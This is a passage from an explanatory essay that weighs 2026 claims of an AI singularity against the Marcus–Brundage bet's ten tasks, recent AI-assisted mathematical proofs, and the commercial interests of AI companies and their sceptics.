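To measure how far AI is from Good's standard, Marcus uses ten tasks from a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage divide the tasks into three levels.

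| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and explain its plot; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| Among the best people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

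Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by judges both men accept. A task counts even if nobody has built a system to do it, provided that building one would take about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on robotics. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, which makes sense as a wager only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91%.

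In the summer of 2026, Marcus counted "no more than two" tasks that AI could do. The year's mathematical results are mainly relevant to two tasks in the top level. The Riemann proof, which came after his count, is surely a discovery of the required calibre if the judges accept mathematics as science. However, Alpöge's guidance may break the rule about human help. For the proof-checking task, Hoque describes an AI system called Gauss that took a few weeks to finish translating a proof by the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska, after a team had worked on the translation for nearly two years. This was reported in June, so Marcus may already have taken it into account. The bet requires 20 successes out of 20 papers from different fields. A system that succeeded with 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time.

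Even if the judges accepted both, AI would still have to do all six of the ordinary and expert tasks, unless it could write a prize-worthy book or screenplay. Marcus's count was his own judgement and may be too low by now. But the bet is about AGI, while Good's definition requires a machine that surpasses people at everything. One clear failure on the list would show that no such machine exists, so Marcus would be right about Good's definition even if he lost the bet.

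Marcus doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment" that people look back on as the singularity, and Altman's essay implies much the same. They disagree about whether a gradual change should be called the singularity, and a mathematical proof can't settle that.

### Who gains from the claim

Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were talking nonsense to "keep the hype afloat". The companies do have a commercial interest, since Altman's company sells access to the models he was praising and Google develops the technology Hassabis was describing. In the week of the Riemann announcement, the Nasdaq share index lost its entire gain for 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*), so technology companies had a particular reason to want good news.

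Sceptics can also have a stake in the debate. Hoque notes that Yann LeCun, who calls language models a dead end for superintelligence, runs a start-up that raised $1.03 billion in March to try another approach. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the industry's claims.

People's financial interests don't predict very well what they will say about the singularity. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, yet The Week reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Wang praised a rival company's result and warned that people might lose control of the technology his own company was building. Such warnings could also advertise the product's power, but if self-interest can explain both boasts and warnings, it doesn't help much in deciding whether either is true.

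Motive matters more when we have to take someone's word for something. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day before Alpöge announced his proof, and he admitted that the timing was terrible. The timing gave people a reason to suspect him of seeking publicity, but it didn't affect whether the proof would pass Lean's checks. No program can check Altman's statement this way, so his interest is a reason to ask him for a definition and evidence, but not a reason to think he is wrong.

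Neither Marcus nor Brundage stands to profit from their bet. Each has promised to give his full stake to charity whoever wins, and the winner chooses where both donations go.
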